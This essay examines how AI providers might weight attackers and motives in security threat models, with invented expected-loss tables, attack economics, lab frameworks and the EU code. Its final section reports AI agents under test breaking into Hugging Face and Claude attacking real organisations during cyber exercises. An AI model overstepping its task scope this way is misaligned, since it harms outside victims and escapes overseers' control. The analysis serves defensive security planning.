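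*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses a similar sum for an ordinary internet user. It adds what the user spends on defence and leaves out losses that someone else prevents, as a bank does when it catches a fraudulent transfer. A provider that refunds a customer for a stolen key likewise spares the customer the loss. The paper also counts each asset as lost only once, however many attacks succeed. This correction hardly matters for rare events. If three states each had a 1 percent chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 2.97 percent, almost the same as the simple sum of 3 percent.

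### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one provider's losses over one year.

| Threat | Actor and motive | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Rival developers, for advantage | 10 | 60% | $2 million | $12 million |
| User data theft | Criminals, for secrets to sell | 100 | 1% | $8 million | $8 million |
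| Disruption | Political groups, to do harm | 50 | 10% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Weight theft | A state, for advantage | 1 | 0.3% | $1 billion | $3 million |
| Stolen access | Resellers, for resources | 20,000 | 25% | $400 | $2 million |

The $400 for stolen access is the provider's computing cost when it refunds a customer's $1,000 bill.

The least certain number is probably the chance that an attempt to steal the weights succeeds. Changing it while leaving everything else alone can move weight theft from the bottom of the ranking to the top:

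| Chance of success | Expected loss from weight theft | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | Fifth |
| 0.3% | $3 million | Fourth |
| 1% | $10 million | Second |
| 3% | $30 million | First |

Weight theft outranks distillation once the chance that an attempt succeeds rises above 1.2 percent. A provider can't tell from a few years without a theft whether that chance is 0.3 percent or 3 percent. With one attempt a year, the probability of going five years without a theft is 98.5 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher one. The provider would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how far friendly testers get. The Hacktron researchers' route to OpenAI's private code is one example.

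Even a reliable ranking of threats doesn't determine how to divide a security budget, because the largest loss may also be the hardest to reduce. For example, spending an extra $1 million on security might halve user data theft and save $4 million a year, while spending it on preventing distillation might only lower the copiers' success rate from 60 to 55 percent and save $1 million.

### Weighting by frequency

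A provider could skip the estimates and weight each motive by how often it has led to an attack. Herley (2016) defends something close to this in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He argues that because nobody can defend against everything, attacks with clear evidence of success must take priority over those without it.

Herley writes about crime committed for money against the general public, where there are many attacks to count. The rule works less well on the list above. Stolen access accounts for 99 percent of the attempts but only 7 percent of the expected loss, so a provider that followed the count would spend nearly everything on its smallest problem. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. This may not matter much for stolen keys, because somebody eventually sees the bill. But the public count of confirmed break-ins at frontier labs is zero, so a provider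 that followed it would ignore weight theft entirely.

### Weighting by the worst outcome

The argument for prioritizing theft of model weights, even if it is very unlikely, is that a provider can't take back a copied file, while it can cancel a stolen key, refund a customer or restart a server. A 0.3 percent chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $3 million. But a company that could easily pay $3 million every year might not survive losing $1 billion once, so it has good reason to give the rare loss more weight than its expected value.

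Herley objects to threat models in which a defender must block every possible attack. With two billion internet users, even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one, so most people never meet the determined attacker that such a model assumes. The model also rules out trade-offs, because if anything short of complete protection counts as failure, almost every individual security measure is worthless.

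This objection is convincing for the general public but much less convincing for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and every intelligence agency knows who they are. Herley himself accepts the stricter model for high-assurance settings.

Florêncio and Herley distinguish attacks on many people from attacks on one particular target. An attacker who tries the same trick on a million people gets the average result, so careful people can protect careless ones by making the trick unprofitable. An attacker who wants one particular target picks the method with the best chance of success for its cost, so the target is only as safe as its weakest point. If a lab has three ways in, with chances of 1, 1 and 20 percent at a similar cost, securing the first two does nothing to stop this attacker. An AI provider has to consider both kinds of attack, because its customers' API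 keys are among many similar targets, while its model weights are a particular target.

Weighting motives by their worst outcome has no clear stopping point, because one can always imagine a worse outcome. Irreversibility doesn't set the theft of model weights apart from other breaches, because nobody can make a leaked conversation secret again either. How long the damage from stolen weights lasts depends on what the thief wants. A rival's gain shrinks when the next model comes out, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous.

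### Weighting by the attacker's profit

Most criminals need an attack to pay. Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected profit as

$$U = (1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N)$$

where *N* is the number of people attacked, *pᵢ* is the chance that person *i* falls for the attack, and *Gᵢ* is what the attacker would then gain. *C*(*N*) is the cost of reaching everyone, and *s* is the chance that somebody such as a bank stops the fraud. If *U* is negative, the attack may work perfectly well on some people and still never become common. For example, a dog's name will open an occasional bank account, but Florêncio and Herley point out that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

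An attacker who wants money also has to turn access into profit, which Herley argues is much harder than it looks. This fits the case of the miner who hijacked a machine with access to Amazon's AI models and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Finding the right victims is hard too. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else.

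Language models weaken this protection because they do tedious work cheaply. Suppose a thief has 100,000 stolen chat histories, and one in 1,000 contains a secret worth $2,000. Paying people $5 to read each history would cost the thief $500,000 to earn $200,000. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, a model could read a history of 10,000 tokens and write a short note on it for about 10 cents. Even if the model missed a tenth of the secrets, the thief would spend $10,000 to earn $180,000, and could avoid most of that expense by using a stolen API key.

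*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes this argument about attacks in general, and adds that a model's mistakes matter less to a criminal than to an honest business. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the criminal loses only about 10 percent of the value. The paper predicted that models would help mainly with common attacks, because they were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That comparison is now out of date. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at both tasks, so attacks on a single well-defended target are probably getting cheaper too.

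Weighting motives by profit fails for attackers who don't want money. Florêncio and Herley say their model excludes revenge, curiosity, the desire for fame, and advanced persistent threats. Applied to the worked example, it would give no weight to the political groups or the state. The attacker's profit can also differ greatly from the victim's loss. A vandal earns nothing and may destroy a great deal, while a rival could gain more from a copied model than the provider loses, because the provider still has the original.

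Profit is more useful for estimating one term in the formula, the number of attempts by criminals. It also suggests defences that make attacks less profitable. Herley proposes planting fake targets, such as bank accounts that exist only to waste a thief's time. A provider could do the same with API keys. If half the keys a thief found were decoys, each real one would take twice as long to find. Anthropic (2026) lists fake model weights among the decoys it planned in 2024. Those would hurt a spy less financially, but they could reveal the spy's presence.

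### Defending shared paths

A provider could also put motives aside and protect the routes that many attackers use. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compare organising defence by function, such as insider security, with organising it by threat. Organising by function gives some protection against threats that nobody has thought of, but it makes priorities harder to set and makes it difficult to tell which threats the defences cover. Organising by threat helps defenders understand what attackers want and how they work, but covers only deliberate attacks. They recommend starting with the functional approach, mainly because its guidance is more complete, and then adding the threat-based one.

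In the worked example, stolen and fake accounts are the obvious shared path. Suppose all of the stolen access, all of the distillation and half of the user data theft happen through these accounts, and together cost $18 million a year. If better detection of suspicious accounts halved these losses, it would save $9 million. Preventing all user data theft would save only $8 million, and is surely harder. The provider would make the $9 million saving without having to work out whether a given account belonged to a reseller or a rival.

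The same detection would not reduce the $3 million from weight theft or the $5 million from disruption. An employee with permission to handle the weights doesn't need a fake account. Attackers with different motives can also respond differently to the same defence. A reseller who loses an account needs another, but a rival may be able to buy logs of other people's conversations instead. Deciding which paths matter most still depends on what the attackers at the end of each path would do.

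It is easier to combine these rules than to choose one. Counts and profits help to estimate how many criminals will try, and defending shared paths is a good first use of the budget. A threat that could ruin the company needs a minimum level of protection whatever its expected loss. Whoever builds the threat model still has to decide whose losses to include, because none of these rules covers that.

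### Whose loss counts?

The worked example covers only what the provider loses. Other people would put different numbers in the damage column.

| Who is deciding | Losses likely to count most | A loss that may hardly count |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Stolen weights and methods, copied abilities, lost customers | A stolen key whose owner pays the bill |
| Business customer | A huge bill, leaked documents, an outage at a bad time | Theft of the provider's weights |
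| Individual user | Exposed conversations, stolen logins | Distillation |
| Government | Help with weapons, a foreign rival's progress, spying on citizens | One company's refunds |

A provider can profit from a stolen key, at least for a while, if the customer pays for the thief's usage. Without contracts, competition or concern for its reputation, a provider that minimised only its own losses would have little reason to prevent such thefts.

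Individual users can usually ignore attacks that need a lot of work per victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains that such an attacker must find victims worth more than average, and that value is often concentrated in a few people. For instance, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth. Most users should worry instead about attacks aimed at everyone, such as the malicious browser extensions. A dissident, or an OpenAI employee whose account leads to the company's code, should give targeted attacks much more weight.

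Losses to outsiders are the hardest to include in a provider's expected-loss calculation. Suppose that stolen weights would cost the provider $1 billion and everyone else an average of $20 billion, because there is some chance that the thief or a buyer would cause a disaster. If the chance of theft is 0.3 percent a year, the provider's expected annual loss is $3 million, but the total is $63 million. A defence that prevented the theft for $10 million a year would cost the provider more than it saved the provider, even though it would reduce total expected losses by far more than $10 million. Liability or regulation could make the provider account for some of the other $60 million.

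Outsiders' losses can also be smaller than the provider's. If distillation takes $2 million in sales from an American provider and gives a rival's customers cheaper models, part of the provider's loss is a gain for the rival and its customers. A government that wanted to keep its lead over the rival's country might still count the whole amount, or more.

SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through text stored on OpenAI's service, shows that an attack can harm its target far more than the AI provider. It used a little of OpenAI's storage and a few API calls, while spies remained in the target organisation's network for months.

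### What the labs and the EU have chosen

The safety frameworks published by the three largest American labs give some indication of how they weight attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concern severe harm to the world, so their security levels barely address stolen keys or lost sales. The security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a similar scope.

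| Framework | What the model can do | Security, or attackers to defend against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan | Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Existing "ASL-3" protections or better |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Replace scarce experts in making new weapons of this kind, or automate AI research | Roughly RAND's level four |
| Google | Give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | RAND's level two, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
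| Google | Substantially accelerate AI research | Level three |
| Google | Fully automate AI research | Level four, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI | Reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or self-improvement | Additional security controls |
| EU code | Pose a "systemic" (very large-scale) risk | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers |

Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks every developer should do. Level four, which is meant to stop many state-backed groups, appears only in the second list. For models that could replace weapons experts, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that automate AI research, it promises ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It says the industry should also be able to withstand attacks by its own insiders,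 including a company's chief executive.

In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. It reasoned that the danger from help with weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on any request is more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This expected-loss argument is reasonable for misuse by the public, but it applies less well to an employee who takes the weights for a foreign government, which would want the model for its own purposes. ASL-3 is presumably still meant to stop an insider as clumsy as Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer.

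Anthropic had made another such choice in October 2024, when it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, saying they weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. Sixteen months later it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a huge scale. The two positions are consistent if the harm from distillation was at first mainly commercial, since the policy doesn't cover commercial losses.

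Google explains its choices by considering which attackers would want each dangerous capability. It says the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal a model the way a group in RAND's third tier could. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that excels at cyberattacks. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and judges that stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation.

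The argument about weapons assumes that whoever steals the weights will also be the one who uses them. A group that could steal the weights might sell or publish them, and then anyone with enough computing power could run the model. Google mentions that a leak could be highly damaging, so it has presumably judged this chain of events unlikely.

Both companies say that strict security does much less good if other developers don't adopt it. If two labs have equally dangerous models and only one is well protected, a thief will steal the other's, and the public is hardly safer. But the well-protected lab keeps its commercial advantage, so it has a private reason to spend money on security even when the public benefit is small.

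OpenAI decides when security controls apply based on what a model can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, covers security under the EU code and California law, but the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

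The EU code comes closest to requiring an explicit threat model. A company that signs it must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. These attackers must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't name states, but the phrase "other expected threat actors" seems to include them. The company must then tell the EU's AI Office how its defences meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's.

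A model is exempt from the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because stealing it would then add little danger. The theft could still be expensive for the provider. Signing the code is also optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2, 2026.

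### Does skill still predict danger?

RAND's tiers and Google's argument about weapons both rest on the assumption that attackers with few people and little money can do only limited damage. AI may be making that less true. Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their owners had mostly used Claude to attack other people, so the study covers misuse and doesn't measure threats to Anthropic itself.

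Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The profile includes technical skill, so they removed skill from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score.

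The number of techniques an attacker used was also a weak indicator of skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The best single marker of risk was using Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The one attacker with a score of 100 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers did. This attacker stood out for using software that let Claude carry out a whole sequence of steps with little human help.

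The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

The weak correlation does not prove that skill no longer matters. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that left enough detail to study, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. The score measures how concerning a case looks, not whether the attack succeeded. It also counts how much the model helped, and an expert may need less help than a beginner.

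Even a modest effect could change a threat model, because unskilled attackers far outnumber skilled ones. Suppose 10 experts each have a 5 percent chance of breaking in, and 1,000 amateurs each have a 0.01 percent chance. On average, the experts will succeed 0.5 times in total and the amateurs 0.1 times. If AI raises each amateur's chance to 0.1 percent, the amateurs' average rises to 1, twice that of the experts, although each expert is still 50 times as likely to break in as each amateur.

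Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score rather than multiply them, because a product is zero when any part is zero. For example, with invented marks out of 10 for intent, capability and impact, a careless user who has unintentionally built a self-spreading program might get 0, 9 and 9, and a minor criminal 3, 3 and 3. Multiplying the marks gives the user 0 and the criminal 27, but adding them gives 18 and 9, which puts the user first. Adding is suitable for deciding which accounts to investigate first. It would be a poor way to set a budget, because an attack that can't succeed causes no loss, however harmful it would have been.

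The same problem can arise in the expected-loss formula when an analyst enters zero for an unknown value. A provider that has never detected an attempt to steal its weights may have missed one, and a zero would remove the threat from the sum. Trying a range of plausible values, as in the table for weight theft, at least keeps the uncertainty visible.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

A sum over actors and motives leaves out attacks that no person wanted, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its cybersecurity tests and found a handful in which Claude had attacked real organisations, apparently believing that they were part of the exercise. A threat model can include such attacks as accidents, using the number of test runs in place of the number of attempts. It should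 also count the victims' losses, even though they fall on outsiders. Defences on shared paths help against these accidents too, because a stolen password that opens only one system is less useful to both a thief and a runaway agent.
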